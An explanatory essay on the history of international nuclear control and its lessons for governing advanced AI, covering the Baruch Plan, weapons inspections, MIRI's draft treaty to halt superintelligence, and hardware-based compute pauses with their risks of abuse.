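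The Acheson-Lilienthal report relied mainly on geography to protect against abuse. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among the major countries and have at most a token guard. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would have similar plants on theirs. The report estimated that the country seizing the plants would then need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect a war. A UN body, perhaps the Security Council, would oversee the Authority as congressional committees oversee American agencies. This oversight was the weaker protection, because it depended on the UN continuing to work. The distribution of plants would have left each major power able to defend itself even if the UN collapsed, and an Authority with no army could not have stopped it from doing so.

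### Baruch's changes and the failure of the plan

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", in a speech introducing what Williams (2005) describes as a revolutionary plan. Baruch kept the idea of an international authority but left mining and refining to private industry. The original plan had relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment, as Los Alamos National Laboratory notes in its history of the episode, but Baruch demanded swift and certain punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to prevent it.

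The veto allows each of the Council's five permanent members to block a decision, so giving it up would have removed a great power's legal protection against the others. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, think the argument over the veto was largely a distraction. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann, among others, pointed out at the time that if a great power broke the treaty, the other members could go to war with or without the Council's permission. Baruch's rule would have changed who could lawfully authorise a war without changing the balance of military power.

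The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. This would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check on the Soviet Union, and the Americans would not consider it. In December ten members of the Commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent because it required control of Soviet nuclear work. The UN dissolved the Commission in 1952.

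Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan failed for several reasons, each sufficient on its own. One was that the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium resources at the start, while the United States could keep making bombs during the transition. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that the Russians had only two cards to play, their uranium and the secrecy of their research, and that America wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

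A better timetable might not have helped, because there was a deeper conflict between transparency and security. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it which Soviet sites to bomb. Stalin also regarded foreign inspectors as a threat to his regime, and by then he was committed to building a bomb. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years and saw no urgent reason to give it up. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mostly for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that more skilful diplomacy would have produced an agreement. They think it would have taken something like Stalin's early death or a rough equality of power, though they warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

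Fear of domination was one of the obstacles. A Soviet physicist who advised his country's delegation predicted that the international authority would "in reality, probably" be American. This was a reasonable worry, since the United States and its allies had most of the votes at the UN. Some Americans did want to impose control by force. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that the Soviet Union accept the Baruch Plan or have its nuclear facilities bombed. Truman's government didn't do this, partly because the public was tired of war. If it had, an arms-control plan would have given one country the kind of supremacy that Caplan fears could lead to lasting tyranny.

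The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The United States and the Soviet Union together had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

### Three ways to control a dangerous technology

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) uses this history to compare three kinds of agreement that might govern powerful AI.

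| | Non-proliferation | Verified limits | International monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may develop the technology | A few leading powers | Any state, up to an agreed limit | One international body |
| What needs monitoring | Mainly trade in key inputs and activity in excluded states | Activity inside every state, including the leading powers | Control of key inputs and any sign of a rival project |
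| Main political cost | A lasting division between countries that have it and countries that don't | Intrusive inspection | Loss of sovereignty, and the risk that someone captures the body |
| Closest precedent | The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 | None in which great powers limited a major weapon they could not replace | The Acheson-Lilienthal plan, which failed |

They argue that a monopoly needs less invasive monitoring, and give the same reason as the consultants. If states may train AI systems up to some limit, inspectors have to find out what each state is doing with its computers. If only the international body may have facilities powerful enough to train the most advanced systems, an inspector who finds one elsewhere doesn't need to know what it is used for. In exchange, states give up control of a technology on which their security may depend.

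The table's claim that verified limits have no precedent is its most contestable entry, because great powers have signed many arms-control treaties. Emery-Xu and his co-authors reply that these treaties required them to give up little. The Biological Weapons Convention had no provisions for verification and banned weapons that were worse deterrents than nuclear bombs, and the Soviet Union violated it anyway. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted defences that didn't work well, and the United States withdrew when they began to look viable. The pattern is fairly persuasive, although few weapons of any kind would meet the condition of being "a weapon they could not replace".

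Emery‑Xu and colleagues suggest ways to keep a monopoly from becoming a tyranny. The body could put its data centres where any major power could destroy them, or require a digital key from every major power to start any training run. Like the consultants' distribution of plants, the first idea would let states stop the body without its permission. But Emery‑Xu and colleagues accept that their claim about monitoring would not hold if even modest AI could help small groups make biological weapons, because a monopoly at the frontier would not be enough and some form of global verification would still be necessary. The world would then have both a powerful central body and intrusive inspections.

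In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) consider it too early to say which of the three arrangements is most feasible for AI. Monitoring may be harder than it was for nuclear weapons under all three because AI, they write, "escapes easy counting".

### What inspections have demanded of ordinary people

The controls that governments built after 1946 were much weaker than any of the plans. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) describes the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, as a set of "partial measures" in place of the monopoly. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let the IAEA check it. Inspectors audit records, measure material, and put cameras and seals in nuclear plants. Plant workers have to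 cooperate, but the system requires almost nothing of anybody else. The five nuclear powers the treaty recognises accept inspections only at civilian sites they volunteer.

These powers have grown over time. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites, and in 1997 the IAEA adopted an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors access to more places at shorter notice. But each state can refuse the protocol, and some have. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA could not stop it, because members can leave and the agency cannot punish anyone without the Security Council. These limits also make it hard to see how the agency could become a world government.

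The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, reaches further into private business and also applies to the great powers. Companies that make or use certain chemicals must report on them and admit international inspectors. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site anywhere in another member's territory, although none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

In the United States this could have conflicted with the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. To avoid this, the treaty lets a government consider its constitutional duties on searches when it grants access for a challenge inspection. Under the American implementing law of 1998, officials must first ask the owner for consent, which the owner can refuse for any reason. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials need an administrative warrant, which a judge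 issues after checking that the treaty covers the site and that the inspectors selected it properly. For a challenge inspection they need a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. The president can also refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

So a verification treaty can coexist with protection against arbitrary searches, but the protection weakens verification somewhat. A foreign government's suspicion may not amount to probable cause, and other countries could use similar exceptions to hide violations.

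In one strange domestic case, American prosecutors used the 1998 law implementing the treaty against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritant chemicals on the door handles and letterbox of her husband's lover and caused a minor burn. In 2014 the Supreme Court overturned her conviction because it did not believe Congress had meant a law about chemical warfare to cover such a case. Officials had applied a power far outside its purpose, which is entrenchment on a small scale, and an independent court stopped them.

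Nuclear and chemical inspections count against the claim that international control of a weapon must lead to a police state. They are weaker evidence about a strict worldwide halt to AI, because bomb materials require plants that are hard to hide, and the nuclear rules left the strongest states free to build thousands of warheads. Nobody has operated an authority as powerful as the one proposed in 1946, so we can't know from history whether it would have abused its power.

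### Powers that came with the weapons

The more severe restrictions on Americans came from their own government. In August 1946, during the UN talks, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which created a domestic version of the monopoly the consultants had wanted for the world. A civilian commission would own all fissile material in the country and the plants that produced it. Congress ended this monopoly in stages. In 1954 it allowed private companies to build reactors, and in 1964 it allowed them to own nuclear fuel. Monopolies over dangerous technology can evidently be undone, at least when an elected legislature has authority over them and an industry wants to enter the field.

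The arms race explains most of the other restrictions better than arms control does. The Act required the FBI to investigate the character, associations and loyalty of people with access to nuclear secrets. Truman extended loyalty checks to all federal employees in 1947, amid fears of communism and Soviet espionage that went well beyond the bomb. Oppenheimer lost his security clearance in 1954, and the government did not formally annul that decision until 2022. The Baruch Plan did not cause these restrictions, because it never came into force. However, the consultants had expected that a control system based only on inspection would also keep track of scientists, so a different treaty might have produced some of the same surveillance.

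Presidential control of nuclear weapons is a clearer case. A US president can order a nuclear attack without the consent of Congress, a court or any other official. This concentration of power has lasted since the 1940s through many changes of government. It exists because the United States has nuclear weapons that it may need to use within minutes, and no president would have had them if the consultants' plan had worked.

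Secrecy is harder to attribute to one cause. Under the 1946 Act, information about making nuclear weapons is "born secret", or classified from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never seen a government document. Congress presented part of this secrecy as a substitute for international control, since it banned exchanges with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until it was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have required the United States to share its knowledge in stages. But once other countries could build bombs, keeping the designs from spreading also became a goal of arms control.

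Both purposes were involved in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had used unclassified sources and interviews. The government argued that the article would help other countries build the weapon, and in March a federal judge barred the magazine from printing it. Officials dropped the case in September after a newspaper published a letter from another amateur researcher containing similar information, and *The Progressive* printed the article that autumn. No higher court ruled on whether the government can treat privately developed ideas as born secret, and Emery-Xu et al. describe the question as unsettled.

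The government's law against ideas had been in force for more than thirty years, but it failed to stop the publication of Morland's article once several people could work out the answer for themselves. The failure was tolerable because his readers still had no plutonium or enriched uranium. A reader of a leaked AI training method might already own a computer that could run it, so the enforcers of a ban would have more reason to pursue researchers and publishers than the American government had in 1979.

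## MIRI's draft treaty against superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California that has studied the dangers of superintelligence for about two decades, has drafted a detailed treaty that would restrict AI research and publication as well as computers. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building ASI with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. That November, four of their colleagues published the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop general-purpose AI from becoming more capable, potentially for decades, while people keep using existing AI. They accept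 that the political will for this did not exist in 2025.

The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* carries a different version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its limits on computing are the same, but its governing council is larger and its rules on research are stricter. Both versions define ASI as any AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Because nobody knows when further progress would produce such a system, both presume that anyone who trains an AI above the legal limit without permission is trying to build one.

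### Limits on training and on chips

The agreement would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. These limits are low enough to rule out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. By then developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed ceiling. People could keep using those models, since many are public and nobody could recall them, but anyone training an older model further could use no more than 10²³ operations.

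Scher and colleagues would rather limit what an AI can do than how much computation goes into it, but nobody can reliably predict a new model's abilities before training it. They therefore limit computation, to an amount that seemed safe with 2025 methods. Barnett thinks the same amount will eventually be enough to train human-level AI, so the limit would not stay safe for long if methods kept improving.

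To enforce the ceiling, governments would have to put every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility open to inspection. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the two thresholds at half their top speed, and when MIRI's team expects governments to have registered them.

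| H100s or equivalent | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

Somebody with 16 undeclared chips could therefore train a mid-sized model in secret but would need two years to reach the ceiling. The last column also shows a practical problem, because the draft gives governments 120 days to find and register every cluster over the limit, but its own timetable leaves the smallest ones until the second year. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but to find small clusters the authorities would need sales records, interviews with technicians, sting operations and informers on the black market. MIRI estimates that smugglers have probably already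 brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

Companies would keep ownership of their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger facility and use it remotely. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and the coalition's council could cap yearly production so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave the coalition.

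### What it would mean for four people

A frontier developer could keep selling access to its existing models but could not build better ones. For a mid-sized training run, it would have to hand over its code, give officials supervised access to its data and use only techniques from an approved list. Both American and Chinese inspectors would have to be at the facility and approve the run in writing. The coalition's staff could ask for copies of the model during training and stop the run if its abilities looked worrying. The staff would share information about the run with both governments, so an American company could expect the Chinese state to learn about its permitted work. Under the looser rules in the version on If Anyone Builds It, an agency would keep this information confidential unless it found a violation, and the company could go ahead if the agency didn't respond within 30 days.

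Under the draft, a university researcher could train small models without telling anyone, and work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay legal. The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for spreading training across scattered computers, and improvements in AI chips. Officials would sort this work into "controlled" research, which governments must monitor, and "prohibited" research, which they must prevent and punish. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research, so a professor at a state university could presumably break the rules by lecturing on it. Researchers who had worked in or near a restricted field could face interviews by American and Chinese officials and checks on where they were employed. The website version also provides for monitoring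 their "whereabouts" and restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.

A cloud customer who only uses existing models would notice little at first. Inspectors would mainly need to know whether chips were running old models or training new ones, and they could learn much of this without reading anyone's data. Training requires much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so slow cables can make large training runs impractical. Other methods in the draft are more intrusive. Operators might have to declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors might rerun some jobs to check, which could expose a customer's private data. Scher and colleagues want these checks to be secure and, where possible, narrow. A customer could also lose the service, because operators would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not verify.

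The owner of a gaming computer would have nothing to register. Even an H100, which is faster at this work than a gaming card, would take 32 years to reach the ceiling. But the research rules apply at any scale, so a hobbyist could break them on an unmonitored machine by working out how to train powerful AI on thousands of home computers. Gaming cards might also stop improving at AI, since officials could restrict research into consumer hardware that trains models efficiently. A gamer in a country that had not joined would be worse off. Members could not sell that country advanced chips of any kind without permission, and the draft's definition of "advanced" covers the processors in nearly all modern computers and phones.

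### Who would enforce the agreement

The United States and China would hold most of the power. They would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus, and they could admit others. The staff of a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections and set the detailed rules, but each Council member could veto the Body's decisions.

These staff would have no intelligence agency of their own, so they would rely on what member states learned from satellites, intercepted communications and hacking. They would pass everything they received, unfiltered, to the US and Chinese governments. Whistleblowers would be another important source. The draft cancels any contract that would silence them and requires members to offer them and their families asylum.

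Any member could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. If the Council agreed, the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and foreign officials could meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. But because the Council would decide by consensus, the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. The two governments could still use spies, but the formal right to inspect would work best against weaker states. The website version avoids this problem by giving the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries one vote each and letting a majority order an inspection anywhere.

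Any member could also use force, as a last resort, on "credible evidence" that somebody was building ASI or was about to start. It could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre, even in a country that had never signed. The force would have to be proportionate, and the attacker would have to state publicly when it would stop and could not use the attack to seize territory or change a regime. Other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025. They want the threat written into the treaty because they think deterrence depends on it.

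These limits are fairly specific, but the presumption about motives makes them easier to satisfy. An unauthorised training run of 2 × 10²⁴ operations, fewer than DeepSeek-V3's training took, would count as an attempt to build ASI. The Council would review each attack afterwards. It would presumably decide by consensus, which would let either great power block a finding against itself.

### How the agreement could change or end

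The United States and China could amend the agreement without anyone else's consent. Other members could recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years, but the Council would not have to act on their recommendations. Under the version on the book's website, any member could block an amendment.

The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had years of success, experts agreed that their methods worked, and there were strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or concentrated power. The treaty's articles include none of these conditions. The halt would end when the Council changed the rules, and either of two governments could block that change indefinitely, including for reasons unrelated to safety.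 MIRI's team regards this veto as a strength because it protects the rules from short-term pressure, but it is also the most direct way a temporary halt could become permanent.

The draft does use a sunset clause in one place. In an emergency, the head of the technical staff can immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. A similar clause with a longer period could have covered the whole agreement, but governments that expected the halt to lapse might start preparing for the race that would follow.

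A member could leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its "supreme interests", a phrase borrowed from older arms treaties. It would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. After leaving, it could still face attack if it tried to build ASI. These terms are meant to prevent a repeat of North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they also make leaving a poor defence against abuse. A small country that found the coalition oppressive could leave only by giving up its AI industry. The United States or China could probably leave without meeting these conditions, since nobody could easily force it to disarm.

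### MIRI's answer on authoritarian rule

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse centralised chips, monitored training and the tracking of researchers. They reply that the present course carries "far greater authoritarianism risk". If a company builds an ASI that follows instructions, they expect perhaps one to ten people to control it, and little would stop those people from ruling permanently. A halt would allow time to create institutions that could govern such a technology. They note that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research, and they expect safeguards to limit any further abuse from new domestic police powers.

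Their comparison is persuasive if ASI is coming soon and its makers will be able to control it. It is less consistent with MIRI's main argument that nobody is on course to control ASI, because a race would then end in extinction rather than tyranny. A race is most likely to produce a tyranny if alignment is fairly easy, but in that case a long halt is also less necessary for survival. MIRI could answer that nobody knows how hard alignment is, and that a halt protects against both extinction and tyranny in the meantime.

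Scher and colleagues suggest a sequence of stages in which avoiding concentrated power is one of the problems to solve during the halt, but the treaty's articles don't require anyone to work on it. Carlsmith agrees that delay could help societies adopt AI while preserving checks and balances, but he warns people who mainly worry about alignment not to assume that a slowdown helps with other risks the way it helps with alignment.

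Scher and colleagues mention multilateral controls, narrow powers and transparency as safeguards. The draft treaty includes some provisions for each, but they protect individuals much less than governments.

| Safeguard | What the draft specifies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Shared control | Each Council member can veto decisions by the technical staff | A check on how governments treat their own citizens |
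| Narrow powers | Research limits cover only work that would advance ASI or undermine verification | An independent court to interpret the limits |
| Transparency | A state that uses force must publish its reasons | A duty to publish refusals and penalties |
| Individual protection | Whistleblowers get confidentiality and asylum | Warrants, and a right of appeal for researchers and companies |
| Time limits | Emergency changes lapse after 30 days, and the head of the technical staff serves at most eight years | An end date for the agreement |

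The vetoes protect the United States and China from each other. They would not protect American or Chinese scientists from wrongful punishment by their own governments. They also would not help a company that had angered its own government, because either country can block a training run on its own. Neither version of MIRI's treaty has a clause like the Chemical Weapons Convention's on constitutional limits to searches. Scher and colleagues also suggest borrowing a rule from intelligence agencies that stops officials from passing on shared secrets without permission, potentially even to oversight bodies. This would protect companies' data but could also hide abuses.

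So the draft includes safeguards between states but mostly assumes the domestic ones, partly because it is an illustration that leaves many details to annexes and national laws. In a country with independent courts, legislators could fill the gaps. China, whose government would be one of the two in charge, has no such courts.

The ban on better AI may be a stronger protection than any of these, because it would apply to the enforcers too. The draft lets the technical staff authorise training above the ceiling for activities they consider safe, but either great power could veto an exemption that favoured the other. The two could still agree to exempt themselves jointly, though the rest of the agreement is designed for powers that don't trust each other enough to do so. Existing AI would also remain available for surveillance, and the draft allows lighter inspections at sensitive military and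 intelligence sites.

### Chips, uranium and democratic backsliding

A more basic objection is that no set of safeguards could make such control of chips safe. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, the blogger thedavidsj criticises the common claim that slowing AI would greatly reduce a huge risk in exchange for a trivial delay, arguing that this depends on how AI is slowed. Some proposals for controlling the world's computing power would strike everyone as draconian in any other context. Because the controls would be severe and the resource so important, whoever ran such a system would have great power, and with democracy in rapid decline, they could use it to make their own rule permanent. thedavidsj thinks the result could be worse than human extinction, since it might include vast suffering, and that these measures are probably more dangerous than the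 risks they are meant to prevent.

thedavidsj, who claims expertise in AI workloads and a leading role in advising the US government on chip exports, disputes a comparison that supporters of chip controls often make, that governments already control uranium without tyranny. Large quantities of uranium, thedavidsj argues, are useful mainly for bombs and electricity, and inspectors can check a power station without knowing how anyone uses the electricity. An AI chip is itself a general-purpose tool, so inspectors would need to monitor the same place where people do their private work. thedavidsj spent months looking for a technical way to detect only the dangerous uses while preserving other users' privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

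MIRI's draft avoids part of this problem because inspectors would only have to judge whether somebody was training a large model, not whether each use of a chip was dangerous. They could often tell from the power use and the connections between chips. Scher and colleagues compare this to nuclear safeguards, and the analogy seems fair for large training runs. It is weaker for a research laboratory or a company that trains mid-sized models, because inspectors would need to see its code and data.

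It would also fail if running a model became as dangerous as training one, for example because existing models could do much of the research towards ASI. Inspectors would then have to find out what people were asking the models to do. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models did not obviously have this research ability. AI has since advanced for more than a year, and they warn that monitoring will become harder, and perhaps impossible, the longer governments wait. If they are right, thedavidsj's objection gets stronger with every year that passes without an agreement.

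The worry about democratic decline is harder to address with better engineering. The treaty would give a government with authoritarian ambitions a register of large computers, a list of AI researchers and a legal reason to punish publication. Advocates can reply that the same government might otherwise gain control of ASI, perhaps by working with the company that built it, and would then be much harder to remove. That reply is reasonable for anyone who expects ASI within a few years. But governments would get the treaty's powers as soon as it took effect, while the danger from ASI depends on a forecast. thedavidsj would accept some export controls and know-your-customer rules for chip suppliers, but objects to stronger measures that rest on overconfident predictions of doom.

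### Policing research

The limits on research have more potential for oppression than any other part of the draft. Carlsmith already finds strict controls on compute somewhat scary, and he considers the surveillance needed to rule out secret research "much scarier".

Scher and colleagues call the restrictions on research unfortunate but necessary, mainly because they think limiting research would keep inspectors out of people's homes. If the computation needed for a given level of AI performance kept falling about threefold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, the limit of 16 chips would have to drop to a single chip in about two and a half years, and it would eventually reach ordinary home computers. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models,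 reduced the computation needed about sevenfold by itself, which is roughly two years of normal progress.

They also expect the burden to fall on a small number of people. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that only hundreds are critical to frontier work. Governments could interview these people and rely on whistleblowers without spying on the public. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, around a million work for the main chip companies, and up to tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. If better methods let small teams make important advances, the authorities would have a reason to watch more of these people.

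Carlsmith adds that if rival governments cannot verify such a ban, each may continue in secret because it expects the other to, even if both think the research could kill everyone. He is fairly confident that controls on compute would hold for a few years, but MIRI wants the option of a much longer halt. Its team says a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

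Democracies have restricted technical knowledge before without becoming police states. Besides the American law on nuclear secrets, Scher and colleagues cite the rules that classed encryption as a military technology. The US government used these rules until 1996 to hold back private companies from developing and using encryption. They are a useful comparison because they covered mathematics and software with many peaceful uses, and the government eventually relaxed them. But relaxing them was an acceptable risk because no single use of encryption threatened everyone. Scher and colleagues say penalties for banned AI research may need to be severe, and suggest countries consider treating a deliberate attempt to build ASI as a crime against humanity.

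They also describe a milder option. In 1994 the International Science and Technology Center began supporting former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work, so that they would have less reason to sell their skills. Governments could do the same for AI researchers whom a treaty put out of work. This would suit the few thousand specialists whom officials could identify in advance, but it would do less about researchers they didn't know of. Scher and colleagues concede that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and commonly available computers.

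## A pause built into AI chips

MIRI's draft relies on inspectors, informers and interviews with researchers. Much of that work would be unnecessary if AI chips could enforce a slowdown without anyone monitoring their owners. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggested such a design, which he calls a soft pause, in his essay *d/acc* (2025).

### Buterin's soft pause

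The title stands for a programme of speeding up defensive technologies without giving more power to central authorities, so Buterin is reluctant to turn to regulation. He would start by making people legally liable for the harm their AI does. If he were convinced that liability was too weak, he would want the world to be able to cut its available compute by roughly 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment.

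Manufacturers would fit industrial-scale AI hardware, but not consumer devices, with a trusted chip that lets the hardware keep running only if it receives a signature every week from each of three major international bodies. At least one of these bodies would have no military ties. If any of them stopped signing, the hardware would stop within about a week.

The same three signatures would work for every machine in the world, so the bodies could not keep one running without keeping all of them running. Buterin wants this all-or-nothing property because he thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules. He also expects the weekly connection to be annoying enough that people would resist extending the scheme to laptops. That seems optimistic, since people already put up with software that checks its licence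 online.

The proposed cut in compute should be large enough to offset two years of better methods. At the eight-month halving time that Carlsmith cites, those methods would make each chip eight times as useful by the end of the pause. A world left with 10 per cent of its compute could then do about 80 per cent of what it could do before, and one left with 1 per cent could do 8 per cent. Methods would probably improve more slowly than that during a pause, but Buterin still calls the idea a stopgap. He expects that whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

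Existing chips are a bigger practical problem because they have no such lock. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four to spread widely enough. If work began in January 2027, the pause would be ready between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful about one shortcut. They think engineers could design and test a secure processor in under two years and then attach it to existing chips, though this would require locating those chips first.

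### Three key-holders

Suppose each of the three bodies has an independent 10 per cent chance of being captured by someone who wants to abuse the system. If all three must sign for chips to run, a single captured body can stop the chips. The chance that at least one is captured is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. If chips stop only when all three bodies agree, an abuser must control all three to stop them, and the chance of that is 0.1³, or 0.1 per cent.

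The second rule is not simply safer, because it makes a justified pause easier to block.

| Rule | Captured bodies can force a halt | Captured bodies can block a halt |
|---|---|---|
| All three must sign for chips to run | 27% | 0.1% |
| Two of three must sign for chips to run | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three must agree to stop chips | 0.1% | 27% |

Buterin's design follows the first rule, which suits people who mainly fear that a pause would come too late. Those more worried about abuse would prefer the last rule, but it would let a single body influenced by an AI company keep the chips running through an emergency.

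The three bodies' risks of capture may not be independent. One powerful state might fund all three, the same supplier might build their signing equipment, or a single crisis might put them all under the same pressure. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that one state takes over all three at once, and each body's separate risk is lower, so that its overall chance of capture is still 10 per cent. The chance of losing all three then rises from 0.1 per cent to about 5 per cent. Adding a fourth or fifth body would do little to reduce this risk unless the new ones answered to different people.

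The figures also depend on how long the system lasts. If each body has a 10 per cent chance of being captured each year, and a captured body stays captured, the chance that all three will be captured within ten years is about 28 per cent, even if the risks are independent. A system of keys that was fairly safe for a two-year emergency could therefore be quite dangerous as a permanent institution.

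A halt could also happen by accident. If each body missed one weekly deadline in a thousand, the chance would be about 14 per cent a year. A grace period would make this less likely, but it would also delay a deliberate pause. Nobody has built a prototype, and Ansari lists unresponsive signatories among the open questions about shared control of training runs, along with how to manage the keys and choose who holds them.

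### Uniform halts and selective permission

The harm an abuser could do with the keys matters as much as how easily they could get them. Under a uniform halt, a captured signing body that stopped signing would shut down the data centres of whoever controlled it, along with everyone else's. It could still try blackmail, and a state with many unlocked chips would suffer less than its rivals or even gain on them. But the halt by itself would not let anyone keep using AI while denying it to others.

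Selective permission to run AI chips would help an authoritarian government stay in power. A government that could license chips one by one could keep its own surveillance systems running while switching off the chips used by an opposition newspaper, a rival company or a foreign country. It could also reward obedience by renewing licences. Each decision would hurt only a few people and so provoke less resistance than a worldwide halt, which means the government could keep making such decisions for decades.

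Most of the detailed designs could be used selectively. Ansari describes one that puts thousands of small security blocks on a chip, each of which stops working without a fresh licence. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. Another design cuts a chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence expires. A third disables chips that cannot prove they are in a permitted region. Ansari expects many states to reject any arrangement that gives one authority this much leverage, and notes that nobody has produced a detailed design that divides the authority among several jurisdictions.

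Bill Foster, a Democratic US congressman and former physicist, told Reuters in 2025 that he planned a bill to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The bill was meant to enforce export controls against smugglers, but it would also have let the US government decide which foreign computers worked. Buterin objects to export controls as a model for AI safety because they depend on trusting one side and not the other.

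A software update may also be enough to turn a uniform lock into a selective one. An H100 checks that its built-in software carries a valid signature before starting, so the company that signs the software would in effect be a fourth key-holder. Designers could prevent some tampering by permanently wiring the public keys used to check signatures into the chip's circuits, but then nobody could replace a key-holder that had been captured.

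### What different checks reveal

Governments might not need to stop chips if they could confirm that people were using them within agreed limits. The least intrusive proposals would check only where chips are. A trusted server sends a chip a random challenge, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Using several servers can narrow down the location. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough, at a cost of under $1 million over several years.

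Such a check can reveal roughly where a chip is without revealing its exact address or anything it computes. Delaying the reply only makes the chip seem further away. According to Scher and Thiergart, the main weakness is the secret key, because a smuggler who extracted it could have another machine answer from the permitted location. The check also doesn't show who is using the chip, since a customer in another country can rent it.

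Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long and with how much electricity. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre declares its jobs, lets a verifier check some of them, and then shows that too little chip time remains for a forbidden training run. A centre with 1,000 H100s has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If it can account for only 700,000, the other 20,000 could supply about 7 × 10²² operations at the speed MIRI's team assumes, or about a fourteenth of the ceiling in MIRI's draft. About fourteen centres with the same gap could reach the ceiling by pooling their work, so small accounting errors matter more as training across several sites improves.

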